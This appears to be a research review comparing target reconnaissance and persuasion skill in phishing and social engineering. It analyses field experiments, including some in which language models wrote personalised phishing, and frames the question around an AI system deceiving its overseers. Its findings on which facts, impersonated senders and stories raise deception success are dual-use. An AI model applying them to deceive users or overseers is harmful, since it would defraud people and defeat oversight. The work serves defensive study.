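# Target research and persuasion skill in human social engineering: which matters more, and what it suggests about AI deception

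## What are reconnaissance and persuasion skill in social engineering?

Social engineering is deceiving a person into doing something that harms them or their organisation, such as giving out a password, paying a false invoice or letting a stranger into a building. Official definitions vary in scope. Among those listed under *social engineering* in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary, the narrowest covers only tricking someone into revealing information, while the widest adds unauthorised access and fraud. Academic definitions also differ over whether the essential act is persuasion or deception. *Social Engineering Attack Framework*, by Mouton, Malan and colleagues, defines social engineering as the use of social interaction to persuade someone to comply with an attacker's request, with a computer involved at some point. Olchowik (2023) quotes a definition based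 on deception. The deception-based definition is safer for studying how much persuasion matters, because a caller who reads out the right account number may deceive a clerk with hardly any persuasion.

Most attacks need a pretext, an invented identity and story that make a request look legitimate. Many also use phishing, which means sending a deceptive message to obtain a click, a password, a payment or information. Generic phishing uses the same message for many people, while spear phishing uses one written for a particular person or small group.

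Suppose a thief wants money from a water company. He could email ten thousand strangers about an unpaid parcel fee and hope that a few of them work there, which is generic phishing. Or he could find out that one of the company's engineers is abroad this month, write to the payroll clerk in the engineer's name, and ask for the next salary to go to a new bank account. That message is spear phishing, and the engineer's borrowed identity and the trip are its pretext. Finding out about the engineer, the trip and the clerk is reconnaissance, which means collecting information about a target before approaching them.

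Some writers define spear phishing more loosely. *Phishing* (2020), by MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attackers' methods, counts a message aimed at a whole company or industry as spear phishing. A message to everyone in aviation may need very little research, so figures for "spear phishing" from different sources can describe quite different amounts of preparation.

### The stages of an attack

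The usual account of how an attack proceeds comes from Kevin Mitnick, a hacker who later became a security consultant, and his co-author William Simon. Their reference chart, The Art of Deception's *Security at a Glance*, sets out a cycle of four stages:

1. **Research.** The attacker reads what is public, such as annual reports, patent applications, press clippings and websites, and sometimes goes through the company's rubbish.
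2. **Contact.** The attacker approaches the target and builds rapport and trust.
3. **Exploitation.** The attacker asks for information or an action, or arranges things so that the target comes to the attacker for help.
4. **Use of the result.** The attacker either has what they wanted or takes what they have learned back to an earlier stage.

Mouton and colleagues think Mitnick's list of stages is too brief. They add a step before the research, in which the attacker chooses a goal and the person best placed to serve it. After the research, they add a preparation stage, in which the attacker uses the collected facts to develop a pretext and a plan. They also add a closing stage, in which the attacker puts the target at ease so that the target does not think back over what happened. They cut Mitnick's last stage because getting a password out of someone is social engineering, but logging in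 with it is ordinary intrusion.

The cycle can run several times within one attack. *A Survey on the Principles of Persuasion as a Social Engineering Strategy* (Khadka, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2019 breach of the Australian National University, where attackers sent four rounds of spear phishing and learned more about the institution as they went. Because an early success also provides research for the next attempt, it is hard to say afterwards how much of the result came from research and how much from the approach itself.

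Mitnick and Simon's second stage also combines knowledge with persuasion. Their chart lists the means of gaining trust as inside information, a false identity, the names of people the victim knows, a plea for help, and authority. An attacker has to find out the inside information and the names, but anybody can plead for help or claim authority. Readers therefore cannot use this model, the best known in social engineering, to tell whether knowledge or persuasion made an attack succeed.

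### What "research" and "skill" run together

"Research" covers two kinds of knowledge. Individual information consists of facts about one person, such as their projects, colleagues or account details. Organisational information consists of facts about a whole group or workplace, such as its procedures, software and jargon. MITRE catalogues them separately. *Gather Victim Identity Information* (2020) covers names, email addresses and the answers to security questions, while *Gather Victim Org Information* (2020) covers departments, business operations and the responsibilities of key employees. A few facts, such as who runs the payroll, belong to both kinds. The distinction matters because an attacker who learns a company's procedures can reuse them on every employee, whereas an engineer's travel dates help only with the few people who deal with that engineer.

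"Skill" also covers two things. A persuasion technique is a general means of influence that needs no knowledge of the target. Security writers mostly take their list of techniques from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who began with six principles and now counts seven, as in Influence at Work's *The Science of Persuasion*, a summary from his own firm:

- **Reciprocity:** people feel obliged to return a gift or favour.
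- **Scarcity:** people want a thing more when it is running out, which in phishing usually means a short deadline.
- **Authority:** people follow those who appear to be experts or to be in charge.
- **Consistency:** people who have agreed to something small tend to agree later to something larger of the same kind.
- **Liking:** people say yes more readily to those they like, and they tend to like people who resemble them, compliment them or work with them.
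- **Social proof:** people look at what others do when they decide what to do themselves.
- **Unity:** people favour those whom they regard as belonging to their own group.

The evidence behind the list comes largely from honest settings. In one study that Influence at Work describes, four times as many homeowners agreed to put up a large road-safety board if they had earlier agreed to put a small card in their window. The people asking were honest about who they were, and the homeowners had no particular reason to be suspicious, so the effect may not be the same size for a fraudulent email.

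Attacker skill, the last of the four, is the stable difference in how well attackers deceive when they have the same information and have been taught the same techniques. They might still differ in timing, composure, or how they recover from an awkward question. The definition excludes techniques that anyone can learn. For example, another study on Influence at Work's page found that diners tipped 14% more when they got two mints with the bill, and 23% more when the waiter gave one mint, walked off, then turned back with a second "for you nice people". Only the delivery differed, but any waiter could learn it from a sentence of instruction, and once they all had, it would no longer separate good waiters from bad ones.

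*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) explicitly separates information from technique, treating how much the writer knows about the recipient and how the message pushes the recipient to act as two variables. In practice, some techniques work better with facts about the target. Khadka and colleagues give the example of a person who campaigns on global warming and so clicks readily on a link about it. This is the principle of consistency, and an attacker can apply it here only after learning about the campaign. Similarity, one of the sources of liking, works in much the same way, since it is hard to deliberately resemble someone you know nothing about.

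### Three uses of information about a target

Facts about a target can help an attacker in at least three ways, and they depend on persuasion to different degrees.

One use of reconnaissance is to pass an identity check. If a bank's call centre asks for a date of birth and the answer to a security question, a caller who has both can get through without being persuasive. The attacker is then usually deceiving one person with details about another. Phishing often supplies these details. One of the definitions in NIST's *phishing* entry describes luring a subscriber into revealing information that lets the attacker pose as that subscriber to the real service.

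Reconnaissance also helps attackers make the story fit the target. The employee names page of MITRE's *Gather Victim Identity Information* notes that attackers use names to write more believable lures, and MITRE's catalogue records that LAPSUS$, an extortion group, gathered detailed information on employees for this purpose. The attacker wants context fit, meaning how well a message matches what the recipient expects from their work and circumstances. More facts do not guarantee it because, as Francia and colleagues point out, a wrong or vague detail can expose a message that would have passed without it.

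Attackers also use information to choose whom to approach. The page on roles within MITRE's *Gather Victim Org Information* describes attackers who learn which employees have access to which data. The catalogue's cases include FIN7, a criminal group that filtered companies by revenue to choose its victims, and Operation Wocao, an espionage campaign that targeted people by their role and privileges. This information doesn't have to appear in the message. In the water company example, the most valuable thing the thief knows may be that the payroll clerk, not the receptionist, can change a bank account.

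A typical phishing test sends messages to a fixed list of recipients and reports the click rate, the share of recipients who follow the link. This can measure how much attackers gain by making the story fit the recipient. Because the list is fixed, it doesn't measure what they gain by choosing better targets, and the test usually involves no identity check. It could therefore understate the value of research as a whole.

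### The claim in a strong and a weak form

People who do social engineering for a living tend to credit research for their success. Social-Engineer, which trains security testers, states in *The Attack Cycle* that the likelihood of success in most attacks depends on information gathering. Its *Information Gathering* calls this the "single most important part" of an engagement and adds that more information always helps. In the trade press, Dark Reading's *Where Hackers Find Your Weak Spots* calls the research phase obviously the most important, because a targeted attack is difficult without the right information. That argument is close to circular, since an attack with no information about its target would not be targeted. Mouton and colleagues also assert, without testing it, that better information makes a trusting relationship more likely.

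An older rival view, in Microsoft's *It Seems So Easy to Gain Access*, attributes the attacks to people skills and describes the good social engineer as an accomplished actor who charms or intimidates people. In *The Art of Deception*, Mitnick, Simon and Wozniak (2003) attribute success to misplaced trust, not stupidity. This explanation is compatible with both views, since either a correct detail or a pleasant voice may lead a target to misplace trust.

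The strong form of the practitioners' claim is that research matters more than skill, and the weak form is that research raises the success rate when skill is held constant. The weak form could be true even if the strong form is false, but much of the writing on the subject offers evidence for the weak form and then concludes the strong one.

People who study AI deception ask whether target research or persuasion skill matters more because an AI system might try to deceive its overseers, the people or teams who train, test or monitor it. Restricting what the system can learn about its overseers is a natural safeguard if successful deception depends mainly on knowledge of the target, but it would achieve much less if deception depends mainly on general skill.

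### What an experiment would have to vary

To decide between the two forms, an experiment has to change research and skill separately. The success rates in this table are invented.

| | Ordinary attacker | Skilled attacker |
|---|---|---|
| **No research** | 5% | 10% |
| **Research** | 15% | 30% |

The weak form compares the figures down each column. It holds in this imaginary case, because research takes the ordinary attacker from 5% to 15% and the skilled one from 10% to 30%. The strong form compares average gains. Research adds 10 points for one attacker and 20 for the other, an average of 15, while skill adds 5 points without research and 15 with it, an average of 10. The difference between those averages always equals the difference between the ordinary attacker with research (15%) and the skilled attacker without it (10%). The strong form therefore holds exactly when the first of these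 attackers succeeds more often than the second, and testing it requires an experiment that includes both.

In the invented figures, research and skill also reinforce each other, since the skilled attacker gains twice as many points from the same research. If real attacks work this way, "which matters more" has only a partial answer. The answer also depends on how much the experimenter varies each factor. Skill might look more important in an experiment that compares ten minutes of searching with the difference between a novice and a professional con artist, and less important in one that compares a month of surveillance with the difference between two average callers.

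Few studies are likely to fill all four cells, because researchers can give an attacker information more easily than skill. Francia and colleagues had one language model, GPT-4o, write messages to 180 working adults using four different amounts of workplace information. This design suits the weak form because the information changed while the writer stayed the same, although the model could vary its persuasion techniques from message to message. It cannot test the strong form because it has only one writer. A study that adds a deadline to half its messages doesn't compare attackers either, since it varies only a technique.

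Contests come closer to measuring both skills. Wordfence's *Understanding Social Engineering Attacks* describes a social engineering competition at the 2014 DEF CON hacker convention that awarded separate points for research and for information obtained in live phone calls. This shows that judges can score the two separately. But if contestants use their own research in the calls, a high call score may reflect either persuasion skill or good research. A fairer test would give every caller the same research file, chosen at random from detailed and sparse ones, and have each caller phone many targets.

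This problem is worse in case histories. A careful attacker probably both researches more and performs better on the phone, so the two appear together in the record even if only one of them matters. Research may even work by improving performance, as Social-Engineer remarks that a well-prepared attacker is less nervous. Comparing crude mass mailings with polished targeted ones does not separate the two either, because the mailings differ in several ways at once. The Information Security Forum's *Social Engineering Attacks* contrasts unresearched messages that play on urgency, curiosity or fear with skilful ones that get both the names and the workplace language right, but the people who wrote the skilful ones may simply be better writers. Failed attacks are seldom described in detail, and even published accounts of successful ones are incomplete. *Social engineering attack examples, templates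 and scenarios* notes that documented examples do not include all the steps and phases of an attack.

A single case can still show that a particular piece of information was necessary on that call. If a recording shows that a clerk refused to go on without an account number, and that the caller had it, then the caller needed that number, however well they spoke.

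## How much does researching the target raise an attack's success rate?

Researchers usually measure the effect of target research by dividing the success rate of messages that use facts about the recipient by the success rate of messages that don't. Field experiments since 2005 have found anything from no measurable gain to a success rate 13 times as high. Much of that spread comes from differences in the unresearched messages, since almost any researched message will do well compared with a widely known scam.

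### A friend's name at Indiana University

In April 2005, Indiana University researchers sent phishing emails to students aged 18 to 24 without telling them about the test (Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues, 2005, *Social Phishing*). They used friendships collected from public social network sites to send 487 students an email that seemed to come from a friend. They sent another 94 students the same message from an invented stranger with a university email address. The link opened a site that asked for the student's university password, although its web address plainly did not belong to the university. The university's login service confirmed valid passwords from 349 (72%) of the students emailed by an apparent friend and 15 (16%) of those emailed by the stranger.

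The ratio is 4.5, but it is imprecise because the comparison group had only 15 successes. The 95% interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 2.8 to 7.2.

Both groups received the same text, so the gap comes from who seemed to have sent it. The student already trusted the friend, so the attacker didn't have to build rapport. The friend's name probably also gave the student a reason to click, since people like to see what a friend has sent. Cialdini's list of persuasion techniques calls this liking, but an attacker can use this kind of liking only after finding out who the student's friends are. The research consisted of one fact per student, and simple software collected tens of thousands of such facts.

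Jagatic and colleagues suspect that as many as 16% gave the stranger a password because of the university address. Their ratio therefore measures what individual information added to a little organisational information. An email can also get a high click rate without impersonating a real friend. Jagatic and colleagues cite a study at the West Point military academy in which 80% of 400 cadets followed a link about their grades in an email from a fictitious colonel. That is about the same as the share of Indiana students who clicked on the friend's link, which Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz put at just over 80% in *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments*.

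The 72% success rate may not hold elsewhere. Jagatic and colleagues chose students by how much the students had published about themselves, because the researchers wanted typical phishing victims rather than typical students. These students may also have been easy to fool. In a further trial, a coding error sent students a message that they had supposedly written themselves, addressed to somebody else, yet 139 of 260 (53%) gave their passwords. The familiar names may have been enough to make a nonsensical message work, but the trial had no comparison group that could test this.

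### Automated research on 7,741 university staff

Collecting data on who is friends with whom is easy to automate, but writing a different email for each person used to take a human. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues tested whether software could now do both for a whole workforce. They worked with the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, which has 7,741 employees and runs regular phishing training.

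A web search for each employee's email address found public information on 4,010 of them. For 3,310 of these, language models condensed the search results into a profile, picked a suitable invented sender from the academic world, and wrote an individual email, at about three US cents each. A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote the emails for another 100. Everyone else got one of two generic emails, either a password notice closely modeled on the university's earlier training emails or a staff survey invitation drafted by GPT-4o.

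A week before the emails started, all employees received a notice that a phishing exercise was coming. Real attackers give no such notice, so they would probably get more clicks. These were the reported click rates:

- 3.7% for the generic survey invitation
- 4.1% for the generic password notice
- 10.0% for the automated spear phishing
- 24.2% for the spear phishing by the human expert

Czybik and colleagues conclude that automated spear phishing almost triples the click rate, and they give the exact ratio as 2.74.

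That ratio overstates what the automated research added. A minor reason is that it includes the human expert's emails, without which it falls to 2.6. The main reason is that the researched and generic emails went to different kinds of people. About 85% of the delivered generic emails went to employees with no public information, for whom nobody could write spear phishing. Those employees clicked at a rate of 3.6%, against 5.9% for employees with public information who received the same generic emails. Some of them may have had accounts they never used. Part of the reported gap would therefore have appeared without any personalisation.

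To avoid this problem, Czybik and colleagues randomly chose 600 of the employees who did have public information and sent them the generic emails. These 600 are the right comparison group, and the paper's appendix gives enough detail to calculate the ratio.

The 10.0% in the appendix should be 10.4%. The appendix's percentages are labeled as shares of delivered emails, and most of them are, but this one is a share of emails sent (330 of 3,310). The printed averages for the comparison groups contain the same error. All rates in this table are shares of delivered emails, and the generic column combines the survey invitation with the password notice.

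| Length of public profile | Generic emails | Automated spear phishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short** | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 2.3 |
| **Medium** | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 1.8 |
| **Long** | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 1.2 |
| **All** | 32 of 547 (5.9%) | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 1.8 |

Among comparable people, automated research multiplied the click rate by about 1.8 (95% interval roughly 1.25 to 2.5). Counting emails sent instead of emails delivered changes the ratio only slightly, to 1.9. The choice of generic email matters more, since the ratio is 2.1 against the password notice but 1.5 against the survey invitation. Chance could explain the gap between the survey invitation and the spear phishing.

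Even the 1.8 reflects differences in topic and sender as well as research. The spear phishing emails were mostly conference invitations, requests to collaborate and seminar announcements. Someone who ignores a password notice might well open an invitation even if it doesn't mention their field.

An email's topic alone can make a large difference to how many people click. *Different Seas, Different Phishes* (Braun, Hörnemann and colleagues, 2025) analysed 68,742 test emails that a security company had delivered to staff at 36 organisations, mostly in German-speaking countries. Warnings of a compromised account drew clicks from 3% of recipients, while limited offers and events drew clicks from 12%. This gap is larger than the one Czybik and colleagues found between generic and researched emails, although topic may not account for all of it because the emails went to different organisations.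 To isolate the effect of research, Czybik and colleagues would also have needed to send an academic invitation from the same invented senders with nothing personal in it.

### Why the longest profiles drew the fewest clicks

Among people who received automated spear phishing, those with the longest profiles clicked about half as often as everyone else, and less than one percentage point more often than the rate for generic emails. If more research made for better emails, they should have clicked most.

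Czybik and colleagues' explanation is that the extra facts made the emails vaguer. When a search found little, the models stayed close to the source's wording and wrote short emails tied to the few facts it had found. When a search found a lot, the models paraphrased more, dropped details and drifted away from the person's actual interests.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. The models departed further from their sources when they wrote the longer profiles, but the emails differed only slightly. Emails typically reused 17% of the words in long profiles and 18% of the words in the others. About 70% of the emails to people with long profiles shared very few key terms with the profile, compared with 65% for short profiles. Differences this small seem unlikely to halve a click rate.

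The people with long public profiles may also have differed from the others. At a university, they are probably mostly established academics, who get many dubious conference invitations and may recognise another as junk even if it names their field accurately. They clicked on the generic emails about as often as everyone else, so they were not noticeably more careful in general. But neither generic email was an academic invitation, so the experiment cannot rule out that they were better at spotting fake ones.

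### The same information in a human's hands

The human expert's emails drew 24 clicks from 99 deliveries (24%). The sample is small, so the 95% interval is wide, roughly 17% to 34%, but even its lower end is well above the 10.4% click rate for the automated emails.

The expert and the models worked from the same public information and used the same invented senders. The expert spent five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing. A difference in available information therefore cannot explain the gap, which looks like a clear result in favour of skill.

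It is less clear what kind of skill gave the expert the advantage. The expert and the models had access to the same facts, but they did not necessarily use the same ones. A person who reads five web pages can pick out the one detail that would make a colleague curious. The models worked in stages, and each stage could lose that detail or occasionally confuse two people with similar names. Czybik and colleagues name the quality of the profiles as the main weakness of their method. The expert may have been more persuasive, or just better at judging which fact to use, which is as much a research skill as a persuasion skill. The comparison also involved only one expert and fairly small models that the researchers could run on their own hardware. More capable models might close some of the gap.

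This experiment comes close to filling all four cells that a test of research against skill requires. Among people with public information, the click rates were:

| | Language models | Human |
|---|---|---|
| **No research** | 6.8% | 4.9% |
| **Research** | 10.4% | 24.2% |

The experiment supports the weak form of the practitioners' claim, that research helps when skill is held constant, but leaves open the strong form, that research matters more than skill. The strong form holds if a less skilled attacker with research beats a more skilled attacker without it. The less skilled attacker did have the higher success rate here, 10.4% against 4.9%, but the expert's 4.9% came from a recycled password notice. If the expert had spent an afternoon on a single message for the entire university, that message might have had a success rate above 10.4%.

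Research and skill also seem to reinforce each other, since research raises the success rate by 19 points for humans and by less than 4 for the models. The recycled notice exaggerates this difference too, but the gains would be equal only if the true generic rate for humans were about 20%.

### Adding only a name

The Braunschweig experiment changed the whole email for each recipient. Two older experiments changed little more than the greeting, so they tested the effect of much less individual information.

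In *Spear Phishing in Organisations Explained*, Bullee, Montoya Morales and colleagues (2017) sent 593 employees an email asking for personal information. Half of the emails opened with a personalised greeting. Of the employees who got the personalised version, 29% supplied the information, compared with 19% of those who got the general version. That is a ratio of 1.5, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.1 to 2.0. Because the versions were assigned at random and differed only in the greeting, the cause of this gap is clearer than in most phishing studies. The research required was trivial, since the attacker needed only a list of names.

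Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz found no such gain. They tested users of an auction site they call "rOnl" ("eBay" in a letter-substitution cipher). Each user received several messages that looked like a buyer's question about shipping, and had to log in to answer. Only some of the messages greeted the user by real name and username. Leaving out the greeting made no significant difference to the response rate, even though the site told users that seeing their username in a message was a sign it was genuine. A suspicious-looking link did reduce responses, to about 11% in one version.

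The disagreement may be due to sample size. Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz had collected fewer than 300 pairs of usernames and email addresses, and a test that small could easily miss a small effect. The pretexts also differed. Auction sellers expect strangers to ask about shipping, so the question already fit the context well and a correct name could add little. An employee who gets an unexpected request for personal information has more reason to look for signs that it is real.

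### Knowing the workplace

If context fit is what counts, an attacker may not need individual information at all. Facts about the workplace could do the same job.

The broadest evidence comes from Braun and colleagues' study of 36 organisations. They classed an email as spear phishing if it used specific information about the organisation, for example by posing as its IT or personnel department. Of 34,973 such emails, 10.5% drew a click, compared with 7.3% of 33,769 generic ones, a ratio of 1.4. Averaging over campaigns instead of emails gives 18.1% against 7.2%, a ratio of 2.5. The ratios differ because a single campaign supplied about two-fifths of the spear phishing emails, and averaging over campaigns gives it no more weight than a test on a small firm. Both ratios are correct, but quoting only one can make the effect of organisational research look either modest or large.

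Click rates may also understate the benefit. In 28 of the 96 campaigns, the link led to a page where people could enter data such as a password. The click rates there were 8.5% for spear phishing and 3.7% for generic phishing, a ratio of 2.3. The rates for entering data were 4.2% and 1.2%, a ratio of 3.4. About half of the people who clicked on spear phishing went on to enter data, compared with a third for generic phishing. A story that fits the workplace seems to keep persuading people after they click, although some of the spear phishing also used a page made to match the story.

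The organisations were not randomly assigned to receive spear phishing. Each one paid for its own tests and helped decide what the emails would contain. The spear phishing emails were also harder to detect according to a standard rating scale. That scale counts visible flaws as well as fit with the recipient's work, so some of their advantage may come from having fewer flaws. Braun and colleagues used a regression to control for scenario, economic sector and difficulty, and spear phishing was still associated with a higher click rate. But the regression can't adjust for whatever led some organisations to choose spear phishing.

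In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), Tu, Doupé and colleagues ran a randomised telephone experiment that tested how workplace knowledge affects a scam's success. They called 3,000 work numbers at Arizona State University with ten versions of a recorded scam, using 300 numbers for each. The versions differed in story, voice or caller ID, but all asked for the last four digits of the listener's Social Security number, which US institutions often use to check identity. Some messages claimed to come from the national tax office. Others claimed to come from a university payroll department, which the researchers had invented, and said that the listener's pay was on hold or that a bonus was due. Because every message was pre-recorded, the attacker's skill on the phone could not affect the result.

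The researchers counted people as possibly tricked if they entered digits and did not say afterwards that they had seen through the call. The payroll calls tricked 39 of 600 people and the tax calls 3 of 600, which gives the ratio of 13. But the payroll calls showed a local number, while those tax calls showed a Washington one. When both showed a local number, the tax call tricked 6 of 300 people and the matching call about withheld pay tricked 21 of 300. That lowers the ratio to 3.5, with a 95% interval from about 1.4 to 8.6. A tax call from a toll-free number tricked 12 of 300, which lowers the ratio to 1.75 when compared with the same withheld-pay call.

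The tax story was also a weak comparison. ASU News' *Study reveals how phone phishing catches its prey* (2019) reports that most people who received a tax call and completed the survey already knew that the tax office does not make such calls. Hardly anyone could have heard of the payroll scam, because the department was new. Some of the gain may therefore come from using an unfamiliar story, which an attacker could do without any research.

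The payroll calls needed very little information, all of it organisational: the telephone directory, the local area code, and the fact that the university publishes a payroll calendar. Even so, that information made more difference than the one persuasion technique the researchers varied. Threatening messages tricked 23 of 600 people and messages promising money tricked 19 of 600, a gap well within chance. When the phone's screen displayed the payroll department's name, the number tricked rose from 21 to 31 of 300, which could also be chance. The researchers report in the abstract that spoofed caller ID had a significant effect, but the test of the displayed name does not support that on its own.

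### The estimates side by side

The ratios measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. A high ratio can also come with a small gain. The telephone experiment's ratio of 13 corresponds to a gain of 6 percentage points, while Indiana's 4.5 corresponds to 56. A few points may be enough for an attacker who needs only one victim in a large organisation. But an attacker who must deceive a particular person would still be far more likely to fail than succeed, even with the largest gain from workplace knowledge in these studies.

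| Study | What research added | Design and sample | Success without and with research | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagatic and colleagues | A friend's name as sender | Comparison group, 581 students | 16% and 72% gave a password | 4.5 |
| Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz | Recipient's name and username | Repeated messages to the same users, fewer than 300 | No significant difference in logins | Near 1 |
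| Bullee and colleagues | Personalised greeting | Randomised, 593 employees | 19% and 29% gave personal information | 1.5 |
| Czybik and colleagues, language models | Individual email from a web search | Randomised among staff with public information, 3,724 emails | 5.9% and 10.4% clicked | 1.8 |
| Czybik and colleagues, human expert | Individual email from the same information | Randomised among staff with public information, 646 emails | 5.9% and 24.2% clicked | 4.1 |
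| Braun and colleagues, all campaigns | Facts about the organisation | Observational, 68,742 emails | 7.3% and 10.5% clicked | 1.4 (2.5 by campaign) |
| Braun and colleagues, campaigns with data entry | Facts about the organisation | Observational, 17,737 emails | 1.2% and 4.2% entered data | 3.4 |
| Tu and colleagues, local numbers | University payroll story in place of a tax story | Randomised, 600 phone numbers | 2% and 7% possibly tricked | 3.5 |

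## Which facts about a target matter, and do more facts help more?

Knowing more facts about a target seems to help an attacker on average, though unevenly. Facts about who the target knows or works with appear to help more than facts that only describe the target, and a slightly wrong detail can hurt the attacker more than it helps.

### Four levels of workplace information

Francia and colleagues varied how much GPT-4o knew about the people it was writing to. Their 180 US participants each typed in their name, employer, job title and responsibilities, a coworker's first name, and a short description of a project they shared with that coworker. GPT-4o then wrote each participant two messages at each of four levels of information, with each level adding facts to the one before. Participants rated how convincing each message was, from 0 to 100, and chose whether they would open its link, investigate,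 delete it or report it. This produced 1,436 usable ratings.

| Level | What the model knew | Average rating | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| **2** | Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| **3** | Also responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| **4** | Also a coworker's name and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Francia and colleagues estimate that each level raised the odds of choosing the link by 28% on average, but the rise was uneven. A name and job title added 4.5 percentage points, responsibilities added nothing, and the coworker and project together added 6.7. Only Level 4 differed clearly from Level 1, with odds 2.3 times as high (95% interval 1.5 to 3.4). They did not test Level 4 directly against Level 3, so it is plausible but not certain that the coworker and project caused most of the increase. The design also can't separate the effect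 of the coworker from that of the project.

How the model used the coworker's name seems to have mattered too. In 300 of the 358 messages at Level 4, a named person wrote to the participant and mentioned the coworker. Participants said they would open the link in 47% of these. The published percentages imply a rate of only about 21% (12 of 58) for the other Level 4 messages, which came from a department or from somebody who didn't mention the coworker. That is lower than the rate at Level 1, where the model had far less information. The comparison is rough, because the model chose the senders itself and 58 messages is a small sample. But it fits with the Braunschweig experiment, where a human expert using the same public information as language models got more than twice as many clicks.

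Participants knew that every message was simulated phishing but still said they would open the link more than a third of the time, so their stated intentions are a poor guide to what they would do at work. The comparison between levels is more reliable, because participants judged all four under the same conditions. The design has two other limits. Participants supplied the facts themselves, so the facts were correct, whereas an attacker who had to find them would get some wrong. Even Level 1 included the employer's name, so the experiment had no level without research and measures only what information about the individual adds to that one fact about the organisation.

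The extra facts also changed what participants said they would do if they did not click. At Level 1, 37% of these responses were to report the message and 14% were to delete it. At Level 4, 28% were to report it and 20% were to delete it. Deleting a message doesn't warn anyone else, so if people behave this way in real inboxes, a well-researched message could give an attacker more time to try other employees, a benefit that click rates don't measure.

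### Whom the attacker pretends to be

A language model may make poor use of what it knows about a target, so it helps to see how people use the same kind of information. For *Personalized persuasion*, Xu, Singh and Rajivan (2023) built a laboratory game called SpearSim in which students attacked other students. Xu's dissertation, *Modeling memory processes in phishing decision making using instance based learning* (2023), gives the fullest account.

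Each of the 28 groups had one attacker and three targets. Each target played an employee of Enron, the collapsed energy company whose internal emails are public, and handled about 80 emails, many of them real messages to that employee. The targets believed the study was about how people manage email. The attacker rewrote three template messages (about a bank account, an attachment and a work account) for each target, making nine attacks per group and 252 in all. In half the groups, the attacker saw only the target's name, gender, location, birth date and education. In the other half, the attacker also saw details of the target's family, bank, employer, position and coworkers.

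Targets suspected 44% of the emails from attackers with little information and 19% of those from attackers with more. If every email that escaped suspicion counts as a success, the success rate rose from 56% to 81%, or 1.4 times as high. Xu and colleagues describe the second group of targets as 2.97 times more vulnerable, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when success is common. Both success rates are well above the click rates at Braunschweig, perhaps partly because Xu and colleagues counted targets as victims even if they only flagged the email to deal with later.

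Xu found little support for the idea that the gain came from better-informed attackers putting more facts into their emails. Within the high-information groups, emails that combined several kinds of fact did not do significantly better than emails that used only the basic ones. This is weak evidence against an effect, since some combinations appeared in only six or eight emails. Four of the five other combinations in the analysis did better than the basic facts alone, but chance could explain each of those differences.

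The impersonated sender seems to have mattered more. When given the bank template, attackers with little information mostly posed as a company or an automatic notification. Attackers with more information tried a wider range of identities, including friends and colleagues. Emails from a supposed friend had 13 times the odds of success of emails from a supposed company, and emails from a supposed coworker had 26 times the odds. These estimates are imprecise, but the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Once Xu's statistical model accounts for the impersonated sender, the odds ratio for having more information falls to about 2 and is no longer statistically significant. This is roughly what one would expect if the information helped mainly by suggesting whom to impersonate.

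Better-informed attackers made about 167 more keystrokes per email, and emails with more edits succeeded more often, so the extra information may have helped partly by making the attackers work harder. The apparent sender also varied with the template. Attackers usually turned the attachment template into a job application that seemed to come from a friend or colleague. The odds of success with that template were about eight times those with the bank template, a bigger effect than that of having more information about the target. Choosing a different story, which takes no extra effort, may therefore matter more than an extra page of facts about the target.

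SpearSim probably makes it too easy to impersonate a colleague. The targets had just taken on a role, and their coworkers were part of it, so a target couldn't notice that a message sounded nothing like the supposed sender or check with that person face to face. But the result about senders is more believable because it agrees with the Indiana experiment, where the same text worked far better when it seemed to come from a friend.

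### Context fit and the cost of a wrong detail

A fact helps a message only if it makes the message closer to what the recipient expects to receive. NIST, the US standards institute, builds this idea into its Phish Scale, a method for rating how hard a phishing email is to detect. The rating has two parts: a count of visible flaws and "premise alignment", which is how closely the email's story matches the recipient's work and is much the same as context fit. The same email about a late invoice could have high premise alignment for an accounts clerk and hardly any for a nurse.

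Recipients describe this fit when researchers ask them why they clicked. In January 2014, Benenson, Gassmann and Landwirth sent 1,255 people, nearly all of them German university students, a link to pictures from a New Year's Eve party (*Unpacking Spear Phishing Susceptibility*, 2017). Neither the party nor the sender existed. Of the 975 people who received the link by email, 20% clicked, as did 42.5% of the 280 who received it on Facebook. They then asked recipients for their reasons and got answers from 117 who remembered clicking and 502 who remembered not clicking.

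Curiosity was the most common reason for clicking, at 34%. Another 27% said the message fitted their situation, for instance because they were waiting for pictures from a company party. About 16% thought they knew the sender. Benenson and colleagues had given the invented senders some of the most common German names, and one student assumed the message from "Sabrina" came from a friend with that name. Among those who did not click, 51% said they didn't know the sender and 39% said the message didn't fit their New Year's Eve, for instance because they had spent it alone or at a party where nobody took pictures.

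Many clickers and non-clickers report judging the message the same way, by whether it made sense given what they had been doing. People may not know their real reasons, though, and some of the non-clickers may have worked out theirs afterwards. The attacker knew almost nothing about any of them, but a story about a New Year's party fits a good share of students by chance, so an attacker who sends it to enough students doesn't need to know which ones it fits.

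A specific detail fits fewer people than a vague one, so it is more likely to be wrong if the attacker is guessing. In Francia and colleagues' survey, participants made 329 comments on whether a message's personal details suited their work, and 109 were negative. One participant received a message about lesson plans and answered, "I don't do lesson plans". Another read about an events team that did not exist at their workplace. These participants had described their jobs accurately to the researchers, but the model had filled the gaps with plausible guesses.

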